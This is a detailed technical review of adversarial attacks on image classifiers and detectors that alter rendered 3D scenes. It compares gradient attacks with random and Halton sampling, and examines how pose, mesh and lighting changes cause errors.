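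Subtracting the gradient, or defining ℓ as minus the score, fixes this. In general, an attack should raise a quantity that is high when the classifier is wrong and lower one that is high when it is right. It therefore adds the gradient of the usual penalty on the correct label, but subtracts the gradient of the penalty on a chosen wrong label if it is aiming for that label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both forms of FGSM, with opposite signs. Liu and colleagues also subtract, because their cost function already contains the minus sign. Jain and colleagues' attacks did lower accuracy, so their code probably has the right sign, although large turns in random directions also cause errors.

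One good reason to use raw scores is that probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the image when a classifier is almost certain of its answer. For one objective based on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the original image, compared with one half at the closest adversarial example. An unsigned step multiplies α by that gradient, so the first steps would be tiny. Raw scores don't flatten out in this way. But lowering the score of the correct class doesn't guarantee an error if the other scores fall as well, as they might when the light dims. It is better to attack the difference between the scores of the correct class and its closest rival.

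The label in the formulas causes a less obvious problem. At step k, Jain and colleagues set it to F(R(θₖ)), the classifier's current answer, although their text refers to the correct label. The two are the same until the attack succeeds. After that, a program that follows the formula attacks the wrong answer and may restore the right one. In the example, the third step would return the scene to a = 0.35 and L = 0.95, where the classifier is correct. The fourth would cause the error again and the fifth would undo it, so after five steps the attack would appear to have failed. Fixing y at the start or stopping at the first error prevents this.

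The Carlini-Wagner formula has a different fault. Jain and colleagues give the targeted penalty, which contains a label t, but describe the attack as untargeted and never choose a t. If a reader took t to be the correct label, the penalty would be zero from the start for every image the classifier gets right, and making no change would minimize the objective. Their description requires the untargeted penalty, in which the correct class and its rivals swap places.

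They also define the norm ‖π‖ as the 1-norm next to the formula but as the 2-norm in the notes on settings. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the 2-norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the two-pixel example, the smallest error under the 1-norm turns the car by 0.30 and doesn't change the light, while the smallest under the 2-norm turns the car by 0.29 and dims the light by 0.06. The difference can be much larger for a mesh. Moving 10,000 vertex coordinates by 0.01 each gives a 1-norm of 100 but a 2-norm of only 1, while a single turn of 0.3 gives 0.3 under both. The choice of norm can therefore determine whether the attack bends the car or turns it.

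The weight c matters for the same reason. Jain and colleagues set it to 0.1. In the example under the 1-norm, the objective for an unchanged scene is then 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.044, much less than the 0.30 needed to cause an error, so the optimum is to leave the scene alone. With c = 1, the objective for the unchanged scene would be 0.44, and the attack would lower it. A real network's scores may change much faster than this toy margin, so 0.1 could be adequate there. Still, Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that works on each image, and they measured changes to pixels, so the values they found don't carry over to radians and vertex coordinates.

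### Settings for VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Every attack on the two classifiers runs for five steps. Jain and colleagues use these step sizes, which for Carlini-Wagner are the learning rates of Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients:

| Classifier | Attack | Pose step | Vertex step | Pose limit | Vertex limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Iterative FGSM | 0.15 | 0.002 | none | none |
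| VGG-16 | Projected descent | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| VGG-16 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.30 | 0.01 | none | none |
| ResNet-50 | Iterative FGSM | 0.45 | 0.01 | none | none |
| ResNet-50 | Projected descent | 0.60 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-50 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.90 | 0.01 | none | none |

In the table, five steps of 0.15 can change the pose by at most 0.75, which is also the edge of the wider range, in radians, that Jain and colleagues use for random sampling, so the attacks likely use radians too. For projected descent, each limit is exactly five times the step (5 × 0.20 = 1.0, 5 × 0.60 = 3.0 and 5 × 0.01 = 0.05). If the steps were signed and the limits applied to each parameter separately, no parameter could cross its limit and the projection would do nothing. With the unsigned steps that Jain and colleagues print, a parameter can cross its limit only if its slope averages more than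 1 over the five steps. Pixel attacks usually allow more total movement than the limit. The rule in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* gives ten steps of one intensity level for a limit of eight levels, so the search can reach the boundary even if not every step moves toward it.

Five steps are very few for the Carlini-Wagner attack. In the original experiments, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image and ran Adam for 10,000 steps at each value. They report that 1,000 steps usually bring the result close to the optimum. Each step requires more computation when it involves rendering, so using so few is understandable, but after five steps the attack has at best found a small change that causes an error, not necessarily the smallest.

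Jain and colleagues chose the step sizes, like the limits, based on the three viewers' judgements of which images looked realistic. The appendix lists only the chosen values, not the rejected ones or how well the viewers agreed, so another laboratory couldn't repeat the choice.

Realism also can't explain all the values in the table. Every pose step is three times as large for ResNet-50 as for the other classifier, although the objects and the renderer are the same. A car that looks wrong after a turn of 1.5 radians looks just as wrong whichever classifier receives the picture. Presumably smaller steps didn't fool ResNet-50 often enough, which would mean that the experimenters chose the attack budget partly according to which classifier they were attacking.

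### Angles, limits and possible scenes

Angles repeat every 2π (about 6.28) radians, which affects any measurement of how far an attack has moved. Yaws of 3.1 and −3.1 differ by 6.2 as numbers, but the two cars point in directions only 0.08 radians apart. The renderer draws both correctly and its gradient is unaffected, but the norm and the projection would count this small turn as a large one. The experimenter can avoid this by adding or subtracting full turns until the difference lies between −π and π.

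The formulas of Jain and colleagues don't include this correction. Leaving it out doesn't affect projected descent as long as the program measures the change from the starting angle, because even the largest limit, 3.0 radians, is just short of half a turn. The Carlini-Wagner attack on ResNet-50 has no such limit. Each Adam step is at most roughly as large as the learning rate, so five steps could turn the view by about 4.5 radians. The view would then be only 1.8 radians from the start in the other direction, but the norm would still include the full 4.5.

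The first version of the study required that applying two changes one after the other give the same picture as applying their combination once. Adding angles meets this requirement for rotations about a single axis but not for rotations about different axes, because tipping a car forwards and then turning it leaves it in a different orientation from turning it first and then tipping it. The 2020 version avoids the problem by rendering each picture afresh from the full list of parameters, but the sum of the changes to the three angles is then a poor measure of how far the object has rotated.

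The limits can decide whether an attack succeeds. Suppose that in the two-pixel example a may change by at most 0.25 and L by at most 0.1. The second step would take a to 0.50, but the projection pulls it back to 0.45. The margin is then 0.04, so the classifier is still correct. We can prove that no attack within these limits would work, because more yaw and less light both lower the margin throughout the permitted range, and the attack has already reached the corner where the margin is lowest. Nobody can make this argument for a real renderer and network, so a failed search there is inconclusive.

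Random restarts make such a failure more informative. Mądry and colleagues restarted their pixel attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were all very similar, which suggests that a gradient search is unlikely to miss a perturbation with a much higher loss. Their evidence comes from small images in which every pixel may change slightly, and it may not extend to a search over a few angles, where an object can look familiar from the front and back but strange from angles in between. Jain and colleagues start each attack from the original scene.

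The projection also has to keep the scene possible. A car should stay on the road, a light can't have negative brightness, and a camera shouldn't end up inside the object. Jain and colleagues assume a projection that does this but don't say how to build one. Clipping each value is enough for parameters with simple limits, although Carlini and Wagner warn that it can work poorly with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, since it changes the current position without updating the optimiser's internal state. They use a change of variables instead. For instance, to keep a light's brightness L between 0.8 and 1.2, an attack can set L = 1 + 0.2 tanh(w) and adjust w freely, because tanh always lies between −1 and 1.

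Limiting how far each vertex can move is not enough for meshes, because two surfaces can still pass through each other. Hull and colleagues list several remedies from the attacks they survey, including Laplacian smoothing, which discourages jagged departures from the original surface, and penalties on the distance between the old and new shapes.

An attack that stops just past the boundary can also be fragile when the renderer is a ray tracer. Redner's images contain random noise, so rendering the same scene again might turn a margin of −0.03 positive. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting, κ, that keeps the penalty active until the wrong class leads by a chosen amount. They set κ to zero in their main attacks, but a positive value would help here. It would also help to render each counterexample again with fresh random samples before counting it as an error.

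## Whether gradients find failures better than sampling

A gradient step takes more computation than a random sample, and it helps only if the loss keeps rising in the direction of the step. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends largely on how many scene parameters the attack may change.

### Many parameters or few

Suppose the loss is linear in d parameters, and the attack moves each parameter up or down by a fixed amount that changes the loss by one unit. The gradient gives the right direction for every parameter, so the loss rises by d units. With random directions, most of the effects cancel, and the loss typically changes by about √d units. For a mesh with 30,000 vertex coordinates, a gradient step raises the loss by 30,000 units, while a random step typically changes it by about 170. The best of five random steps raises it by roughly 200.

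Three angles that can each go up or down give only eight combinations, and five random tries include the best one 49% of the time. The gradient therefore has almost no advantage left, even on a linear loss, which is the ideal case for it.

Real losses have local peaks. As a car turns, for example, the loss might rise to a small peak at 10 degrees, fall again, and get high enough to cause an error only at 35 degrees. A gradient search that starts from the original pose stops at the small peak, while a sampler has a fair chance of trying a pose beyond it.

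Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared gradient search with random sampling and grid search on flat images. All three methods searched over three parameters: a rotation of up to 30 degrees, and horizontal and vertical shifts of up to about 10% of the image's size. The gradient search took 200 steps from a random setting. Random sampling kept the worst of ten settings, and grid search tried every combination of 5 × 5 shifts and 31 angles. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks on CIFAR10, ImageNet and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

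| Search | Settings tried per image | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Gradient | 200, each with a backward pass | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random | 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid | 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random guesses lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did on all three datasets. For an ImageNet network trained with random rotations and shifts, the gradient search did not lower accuracy, which was 66.0% without it and 66.1% with it.

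Faulty gradients can't explain this, because rotating a flat image with smooth interpolation avoids the gradient problems that renderers have at edges. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few images and found many low local peaks. On MNIST they also found large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fool a network often form several separate bands. Dividing the 200 gradient steps among twenty starting points might have found more failures, so the experiment is stronger evidence against one long gradient search than against using gradients at all. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that a grid finds the most failures. A finer grid of 7,500 settings lowered accuracy only slightly further, so the coarser grid was already close to the true worst case.

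### Sampling against gradients on rendered objects

Jain and colleagues compared their three gradient attacks with two kinds of sampling that changed only the pose. One drew rotations of up to 0.75 radians (43 degrees) either way, and the other drew rotations of up to 0.3 radians (17 degrees).

The more successful sampler used a Halton sequence, a fixed list of numbers between 0 and 1 in which later numbers fill the gaps between earlier ones. The nth number is n written in binary, with its digits reversed and placed after the point. So 1 becomes 0.1 in binary, which is 1/2, and 2, which is 10 in binary, becomes 0.01, or 1/4. The next three are 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8. Stretched over the wide range, these five numbers give rotations of 0, −0.375, 0.375, −0.5625 and 0.1875 radians. A second angle follows the same rule in base 3 and a third in base 5, so that the angles don't move in step. Five independent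 random draws have a 1 in 16 chance of all falling on the same side of zero, which can't happen with a Halton sequence.

For each test image, Jain and colleagues rendered five samples using Halton sampling and checked whether any fooled the classifier. If several did, they kept the one whose wrong label received the highest probability. Their appendix describes random sampling in the same words, including "using Halton sampling", which is evidently a copying error. They therefore probably drew five random samples per image too.

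The next table gives the accuracy after each search. The largest pose changes are calculated from the step sizes and limits in the previous section, assuming those are also in radians.

| Search | Largest pose change, VGG-16 | Accuracy, VGG-16 | Largest pose change, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halton, wide | 0.75 | 27.4% | 0.75 | 38.3% |
| Random, wide | 0.75 | 58.2% | 0.75 | 52.0% |
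| Halton, narrow | 0.3 | 75.7% | 0.3 | 79.3% |
| Random, narrow | 0.3 | 83.0% | 0.3 | 74.9% |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.75 | 52.9% | 2.25 | 46.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | about 1.5 | 48.5% | about 4.5 | 69.7% |
| Projected descent | 1.0 | 65.7% | 3.0 | 61.2% |

Halton sampling over the wide range did the most damage to both networks. (The text of the study names iterative FGSM as the most damaging search on ResNet-50, but its own table puts Halton 8.5 points lower.)

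The fairest comparison is on VGG-16, where iterative FGSM could turn the view exactly as far as the wide samplers could. Although it could also move the vertices, it left accuracy 25 points higher than Halton sampling did. When it changed only the pose, accuracy was 61.5%, slightly higher than under plain random sampling. On ResNet-50, the gradient attacks had three to six times the sampler's range but still lowered accuracy less than Halton sampling did.

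I wouldn't give much weight to Halton sampling's lead over random sampling, because cars account for 57% of it on VGG-16 and about 90% on ResNet-50. VGG-16 classified 43.6% of the cars correctly after random sampling but only 1.7% after Halton sampling. If the program restarted the Halton sequence for every image, all the cars got the same five rotations, and a single rotation that happened to be bad for cars would have made VGG-16 misclassify nearly all of them. Halton sampling also did worse than random sampling in the narrow range on ResNet-50, which again suggests that luck played a part.

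The gradient attacks may have been weaker than necessary. They took only five steps from one starting point. As printed, their formulas can also undo a success, whereas the samplers always kept their best attempt. The Carlini-Wagner attack is also designed to accept less damage in order to keep the change small. The table therefore shows that sampling beat these attacks, but not that it would beat a carefully tuned one.

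### Information worth

Accuracy treats all errors alike, so Jain and colleagues also propose a score called information worth, which is meant to show how useful a set of images would be as training data. It sorts the images into groups by the label that the classifier gives them and measures how mixed the true labels are in each group:

information worth = γ₁E₁ + γ₂E₂ + … + γ_L E_L

where L is the number of labels and γᵢ is the share of images in group i. Eᵢ is the entropy of the group, a measure of disorder. It equals −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …), where each p is the share of the group that has a particular true label.

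If a classifier labels four cars and four boats correctly, each predicted group contains a single true label, so both entropies and the score are zero. If it mistakes one boat for a car and one car for a boat, each group is three-quarters one class and one-quarter the other. With natural logarithms, each group's entropy is then −(0.75 × ln 0.75 + 0.25 × ln 0.25) = 0.56, which is also the score. If each group were half cars and half boats, the score would be 0.69.

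The full version weights each image by its realism, which is 1 minus the scaled LPIPS distance from the original image. LPIPS compares two pictures by how differently a neural network responds to them. If the boat in the "car" group has a realism of 0.5 and everything else has 1, the group counts as three cars and half a boat, and its entropy falls to 0.41. The measure has a binary form, which puts each image in one group, and a fractional form, which divides each image among the groups according to the classifier's probabilities.

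On VGG-16, the binary scores were 1.11 for wide Halton sampling, 0.96 for Carlini-Wagner, 0.89 for iterative FGSM, 0.81 for wide random sampling and 0.72 for projected descent. Unaltered images scored 0.11. On ResNet-50, Halton sampling and iterative FGSM had almost the same binary score, at 0.979 and 0.978. Iterative FGSM had the higher fractional score, at 1.033 compared with 1.029 for Halton sampling. This small difference is the only basis for the study's statement that iterative FGSM produced the most informative images for ResNet-50.

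By the study's own measure, gradients came second on one network and tied on the other. The measure is also flawed, because a classifier that called every car a boat and every boat a car would score zero, although every image would be useful for correcting it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't imply high accuracy, but they don't discuss how this affects the ranking of training images.

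The realism weights also can't penalise a method whose images all look equally odd. Both γ and p are shares, so halving the realism of every image leaves the score unchanged. The weights only reduce the influence of images that look odd compared with the rest. Retraining the classifier on the sampled poses would be a more direct test of usefulness, but the study doesn't report doing this.

### Counting the renders

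Jain and colleagues' remaining argument is efficiency. They concede that wide Halton sampling scored highest but call it "highly sample inefficient", because it renders five images for each one it keeps.

Each of the gradient attacks' five steps also begins by rendering the current scene and classifying the picture. Each step then needs a backward pass through the classifier and the renderer, and the attack ends with one more render to see the result. Engstrom and colleagues report that their training became about six times slower when they replaced one forward and one backward pass with ten forward and one backward, so the two kinds of pass must take about the same time. On that basis, five gradient steps take about as long as ten samples. With Redner's slow gradients, they probably take longer.

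Sampling also needs less computation per failure. On VGG-16, wide Halton sampling fooled the classifier on 72.6% of images, or one for every 6.9 renders, while Carlini-Wagner fooled it on 51.5%, or one for every 9.7 steps. On ResNet-50, Halton sampling needed 8.1 renders per failure and iterative FGSM needed 9.4 steps. The claim that gradient attacks are more sample-efficient holds only if a whole five-step attack counts as one sample.

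Failures were also common here. If five samples together fool VGG-16 on 72.6% of images, a single sample must fool it at least 14.5% of the time on average, or about one time in seven. The rate for Dreossi and colleagues' pasted road scenes was about one in a hundred. The original case for gradients assumed that failures are hard to find, which isn't true for these objects.

### Measuring slopes with ordinary renders

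An attacker can also estimate a gradient without a differentiable renderer by using finite differences. This means nudging each parameter up and down, rendering both scenes, and dividing the difference in loss by the difference between the two parameter values. The method takes two renders per parameter, which is impractical for 30,000 vertex coordinates but practical for a pose. It also captures the effect of moving outlines, because it compares two finished images.

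Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, compared finite-difference gradients with random search and with gradients from the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer. They used 30 detailed models, mostly of vehicles and street objects, and Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. Each search had to find a pose that produced a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing an error of any kind. For each object they chose the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often in earlier random sampling, and ran 50 trials of each method on each label. Every trial began with 300 random poses, ten at each of 30 distances from the camera, and continued for 100 iterations.

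| Search | Trials that reached the label (median) | Highest probability of the label (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

Finite differences did best, so gradients can be useful even on a rough loss surface if the search starts from the best of several hundred random poses. But the methods used unequal numbers of renders. Alcorn and colleagues store each of the three angles as a sine and a cosine, to avoid the jump at a full turn, so each pose has nine parameters and each iteration takes 18 renders. Including the initial 300, a finite-difference trial used about 2,100 renders and a random one about 400. Five random trials would therefore use about as many renders as one finite-difference trial, and at a 78% success rate, all five would fail only about once in 2,000 attempts. Random search was therefore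 probably the more efficient way to reach the target label at all. The higher probabilities from finite differences do suggest that gradients help improve a pose once the search has found one close to the target label.

The result for the differentiable renderer is weaker evidence. Alcorn and colleagues caution that it isn't directly comparable with the others, because they had to match the lighting by eye and subdivide the meshes by hand. They found the gradients "surprisingly noisy", and got the best results by building each pose out of 50 successive rotations instead of one. Viewing the object from six cameras at once gave worse results. In a cleaner test within the same renderer, finite differences also beat the built-in gradients, but they give no figures. This renderer's gradients are approximate by design, so the 32% result is weak evidence about Redner.

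The ordinary renderer was also several orders of magnitude faster than the differentiable one, so 18 ordinary renders took far less time than one differentiable render.

### Searching for a region of bad views

All the searches so far return a single pose. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, look for a whole region of camera positions and angles from which a classifier fails. They describe the region as a bell-shaped probability distribution over six camera numbers, squeezed to stay within set limits, and maximise

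average loss over the region + λ × entropy of the region

The entropy term rewards a distribution that covers a wide region of viewpoints. Without it, the distribution would tend to shrink to the single worst viewpoint, which a person holding a real camera could hardly reproduce exactly.

Dong and colleagues render with a radiance field, which is differentiable, but they don't use its gradients because doing so would need too much memory. Fitting the field needs gradients for only some of the pixels at a time, but a classifier needs the whole image, so gradients would have to be computed through every pixel at once. For a 400 by 400 pixel image, that would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. They use natural evolution strategies instead. At each iteration they draw 50 viewpoints from the current distribution, measure the loss at each, and move the distribution's centre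 in proportion to the average of loss × offset from the centre. For example, if a view 0.1 to the right has a loss of 2 and a view 0.1 to the left has a loss of 1, the average is (0.2 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.05, so the centre moves right. Averaging over a region tends to cancel out small bumps in the loss. A run of 100 iterations takes 5,000 renders per object.

With λ at 0.01, 88.8% of the viewpoints drawn from the finished distribution fooled ResNet-50, compared with 54.0% for what Dong and colleagues call random search. That name is misleading, because they took 100 random viewpoints per object and reported the share that fooled the model, without keeping the worst. Since more than half of random views fool the model, an attacker who wants only one will usually find it within a few tries. With its 5,000 renders, the optimization finds a region in which nearly every view fools the model. The entropy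 term widened that region, raising the spread in yaw from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees while lowering the success rate only from 92.0% to 88.8%.

A single bell-shaped distribution can cover only one such region. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) criticises ViewFool for this limit, because the loss has several peaks. It also finds the method too slow to run inside a training loop. Dong and colleagues had themselves suggested covering more regions with repeated runs from different starting points, or with a mixture of distributions.

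Evolution strategies can also search for failures close to the original scene. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) introduces CMA-Search, which repeatedly samples camera and light settings, concentrating on those near the most damaging ones. It stays within the range of settings on which the network was trained, so unfamiliar views alone don't explain the failures it finds. When it changed only the lighting, it found an error in 42% of cases on ResNet18, with an average change of 6.5%. Changing the camera caused errors in 85% of cases on transformers, a newer type of network.

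### Choosing a search

When only a few pose angles vary, an experimenter should start by sampling. Sampling needs no gradients, the renders can run in parallel, and with three parameters a grid of several hundred points is nearly enough to show whether a failure exists. A grid soon requires too many renders as parameters are added (six parameters with ten values each make a million scenes), but random or Halton sampling remains a low-compute baseline that any more sophisticated method ought to beat.

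To find the smallest rotation that causes an error, or an error with high confidence, it makes sense to start from the best samples and refine them with finite differences. A differentiable renderer could also do the refining if its gradients are accurate and a backward pass takes less compute than about a dozen ordinary renders. Evolution strategies suit renderers that supply no gradients or need too much memory to compute them, and they are the natural choice when the search needs to find more than one bad view.

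Gradients are hard to replace when an attack changes vertices, textures or detailed lighting, because these involve hundreds or thousands of parameters and random changes to them mostly cancel out. Jain and colleagues' attacks include vertices, but most of the damage came from changes to pose, where a differentiable renderer helps least. A fair test of their approach would give every method the same parameters, limits and computing time, and then count the failures each one finds.

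## Which scene changes cause errors, and whether people still recognise the object

For VGG-16, turning an object caused far more errors than reshaping it. Jain and colleagues ran each of their three attacks on the vertices alone, the pose alone and both together. The model's accuracy was 98.6% before the attacks, and the table gives its accuracy afterwards.

| Attack | Vertices only | Pose only | Both |
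|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 89.2% | 54.3% | 48.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | 86.2% | 61.5% | 52.9% |
| Projected descent | 89.7% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

Jain and colleagues correctly conclude that changing several parameters together is more effective than changing one, but the combined effect seems to be little more than two independent changes would produce. If the two changes in the Carlini-Wagner attack worked independently, accuracy under both would be 0.892 × 0.543 / 0.986 = 49.1%, and they measured 48.5%.

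How much more damage pose changes do than vertex changes also depends on how far the attack can change each. Carlini-Wagner could turn the view by about 1.5 radians (86 degrees) and move each vertex coordinate by about 0.05. Iterative FGSM did the most damage through the vertices, even though it could move each coordinate by only 0.01, probably because its signed steps are always full-sized.

### Differences between classes

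When Jain and colleagues attacked VGG-16, accuracy on buses fell from 96.9% to zero, while accuracy on airplanes fell only from 99.9% to 88.3%. Shape alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, although an airplane shows its wings from most angles and nothing else in the dataset has wings, whereas a bus at an odd angle might pass for a train or a car. ResNet-50 still labelled 74.0% of the buses correctly under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but it got no skateboards or towers right, and only 1.0% of the trains and 2.5% of the boats. Those four classes make up 13% of the test images and account for 43% of the errors.

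ResNet-50 fails on some of these classes after much smaller turns. In the narrow random sampling, which rotates the view by at most 17 degrees, it scored 2% on trains, 4% on towers, 12% on skateboards and 17% on boats, but 100% on airplanes and helmets. The training set has 1,100 boats and only 210 helmets, so a shortage of training images doesn't explain the difference. The newly trained final layer may have learned to recognise boats from a narrow range of views.

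### Combined changes and the street detector

Mean average precision (mAP) describes a detector better than a single percentage of correct answers because it accounts for missed objects, boxes drawn around nothing and wrong labels. For one class, the scorer sorts the detector's boxes by confidence, highest first, and goes down the list. Each time a box finds another real object, the scorer records the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are right. Objects that the detector never finds count as zero. The average of these values is the average precision for the class, and mAP is the mean over classes. Suppose a street contains two cars and the detector draws three boxes, which in order of confidence are right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 at the first car and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83, or 83 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

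Jain and colleagues made 50 attacked images for each combination of changes to their street scenes. SqueezeDet's mAP on the unaltered images was 99.4.

| What the attack changed | mAP |
|---|---|
| Any one of colour, weather, foliage, position, rotation and mesh | 98.2 to 99.7 |
| Rotation and mesh | 98.7 |
| Position and rotation | 82.0 |
| Position and mesh | 80.8 |
| Position, rotation and mesh | 65.9 |

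This is quite unlike the pattern for VGG-16. Moving the cars lowered the score by 0.2 points and deforming them lowered it by 0.7, but doing both lowered it by 18.6. The filled-in patches of road behind moved cars can't fully explain this drop, because moving the cars without deforming them also leaves patches and hardly changed the score.

Chance may explain part of the pattern. mAP gives every class equal weight, so in a set of 50 images a few errors in a rare class can shift the score by many points. The effect of the full combination is better established, because mAP also fell by 28 points in the test of 882 images.

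Recall stayed at 100% for all four combinations in the table, and fell only from 93.6% to 93.2% in the larger test. The detector was therefore still finding nearly all the vehicles, and most of the decline in performance probably came from false or mislabelled boxes. In one of the printed examples, it detects pedestrians in a street that has none.

Jain and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that SqueezeDet is vulnerable to changes in geometry, and point out that deformed cars are common at accident scenes, where a detector needs to work. But the deformed meshes did almost no harm by themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that SqueezeDet overlooks damaged cars.

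### Strange poses and small turns

Alcorn and colleagues tested Inception-v3 on objects in nearly every pose they can take. They rendered each of their 30 3D object models on a plain background at random positions, distances and rotations. For the median object, the classifier labelled 3.09% of the images correctly.

Alcorn and colleagues also rendered 36 common views of each object, keeping it upright and turning it to face twelve directions at each of three distances. Inception-v3 classified 83.2% of these correctly, slightly more than the 77.5% it achieves on ImageNet photographs, so poor 3D models don't explain the errors.

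The 3% figure is an average over mostly strange poses. A random rotation usually leaves a bus on its side, its nose or its roof. The common views place the object 4, 6 or 8 units from the camera, while the random ones spread over a range of 28 units. Correct answers are concentrated among objects near the camera, so some of the failures must occur because the object is small in the picture. Alcorn and colleagues call naming an object in an arbitrary pose "an ill-posed task".

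Orientation matters a great deal, though. The classifier was far more accurate on ball-like objects, which look much the same however they turn. The researchers also varied the pitch and roll of 15 four-wheeled vehicles while holding everything else still, and at 83% of the settings the classifier got all 15 wrong. Across the 30 objects, random poses produced 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, usually with low confidence. The typical probability was 0.21 for a wrong label and 0.41 for a right one.

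In a second experiment, Alcorn and colleagues measured how far a correctly classified object has to move before the label changes. For each object, they picked 100 poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly, then changed one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The table gives medians.

| Parameter | Random values that caused an error | Smallest change that did |
|---|---|---|
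| Yaw | 69% | 10.3 degrees |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0 degrees |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2 degrees |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |

The starting poses in this experiment came from the random sample, of which only about 3% was correct. Many of them therefore probably lie in small regions of correct answers surrounded by errors. An ordinary front or side view may be much safer, so the experiment doesn't show that a bus photographed from the front becomes unrecognisable after a turn of 8 degrees. The 83.2% on common views, which are 30 degrees apart, suggests that turning an upright object is often harmless.

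For a camera beside a road, yaw is the angle that varies most. A large pitch or roll means a steep hill or a crash, so errors at those angles are rarer but potentially more serious. Jain and colleagues' narrow sampling starts from the original view, so it is closer to the everyday case. Its results differ so much between trains and airplanes that a single figure for "sensitivity to rotation" has little meaning.

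### The disagreement over lighting

Jain and colleagues report in one sentence, without giving numbers, that changing the lighting did not affect classification accuracy. Alcorn and colleagues found a small effect. Liu and colleagues found lighting that makes a classifier label a T-shirt as a miniskirt, and Zeng and colleagues fooled their classifiers on a minority of images by changing the lighting. The experiments differ enough that all of these results could be right.

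| Study | What the experimenters could change | Starting images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | "Environment lighting", not specified further | Renders of 12 very different classes | No effect on accuracy |
| Alcorn and colleagues | Brightness of white light, at three fixed settings | Random poses, about 3% correct | Median difference of 2.29 points |
| Zeng and colleagues | Light intensity from each direction | Correctly classified renders | Errors on 30% of images (AlexNet) and 14% (ResNet-34) |
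| Liu and colleagues | 147 lighting coefficients | Views chosen to be correctly classified | T-shirt labelled as miniskirt |

Alcorn and colleagues lit each object with a white light from directly above and an even background light, and made both brighter or dimmer together. For each object, they took the largest difference in accuracy between any two settings. The median of these differences was 2.29 percentage points. Accuracy was only about 3% to begin with, so it had little room to fall, and even a small difference in points could be a large relative change. If accuracy rose from 2.0% to 4.3%, for example, the classifier would be right more than twice as often.

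Lighting also affected which mistakes the classifier made. Alcorn and colleagues listed the 50 most frequent labels for each object under each of the three lighting settings. For the median object, only 47% of the labels on at least one list appeared on all three. Their evidence supports their conclusion that strange poses cause errors under all three settings, but it doesn't show how much lighting matters for an object in a familiar pose.

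Liu and colleagues began with familiar views, lit by measured real-world light, and used gradients to adjust the brightness and colour of the light from every direction. ResNet-101 originally gave the label "T-shirt" a probability of 86%. Under the new lighting, its top label was "miniskirt" at 28%, followed by "T-shirt" at 21%. The change mainly lowered the classifier's confidence, rather than producing a confident wrong answer. The classifier also had 1,000 possible labels, including several other garments. To cause an error in Jain and colleagues' dataset, the light would have to make a car look more like a boat or a trashcan, which is probably harder.

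Liu and colleagues' three-parameter daylight model showed that the number of parameters also matters. CMA-Search found lighting errors even within the range of lights used in training.

Jain and colleagues' null result for lighting is hard to interpret. Their tables of settings give step sizes for pose and vertices but not for lighting. Without the step size or the number of lighting parameters, one can't tell whether VGG-16 withstood a strong attack or whether the attack hardly changed the light.

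### Light that works from many views, and shapes that work from one

A lighting change affects the whole object, so it can keep causing errors as the camera moves. Liu and colleagues collected 500 correctly classified views of a shape, optimised the lighting or the mesh for some of them, and tested the result on views they had not used in the optimisation.

| Views used in the attack | Unseen views fooled by the lighting | Unseen views fooled by the mesh |
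|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 64.2% | 3.6% |

The altered meshes were very effective at fooling classifiers from the intended view. In one case, ResNet-101 went from 99% confidence in "banana" to 91% in "slug". But the effect vanished from almost any other view. Liu and colleagues used this to build what they call an optical illusion, a jaguar that the classifier labels as a cat from one side and a dog from another.

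Alcorn and colleagues object that such tiny changes to geometry have much the same effect as changing the texture. The results for unseen views support this objection. If the attack had made the banana slug-shaped, it should have fooled the classifier from many directions, whereas a pattern of light and dark made by slightly tilting the triangles may work in only one picture. These small vertex changes therefore behave rather like a pixel attack.

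### Physical changes against pixel changes

Zeng and colleagues compared pixel and physical attacks by how much each changed the final image, measured as the root-mean-square colour change across all pixels. The table gives the results from the final version of their study, with the visible change in thousandths of full intensity.

| What the attack changed | AlexNet, success | AlexNet, visible change | ResNet-34, success | ResNet-34, visible change |
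|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 5.7 | 99.6% | 5.1 |
| Surface normals | 89.3% | 10.8 | 88.4% | 9.3 |
| Lighting | 29.6% | 25.8 | 14.2% | 29.3 |
| Material | 18.9% | 25.8 | 3.4% | 55.2 |
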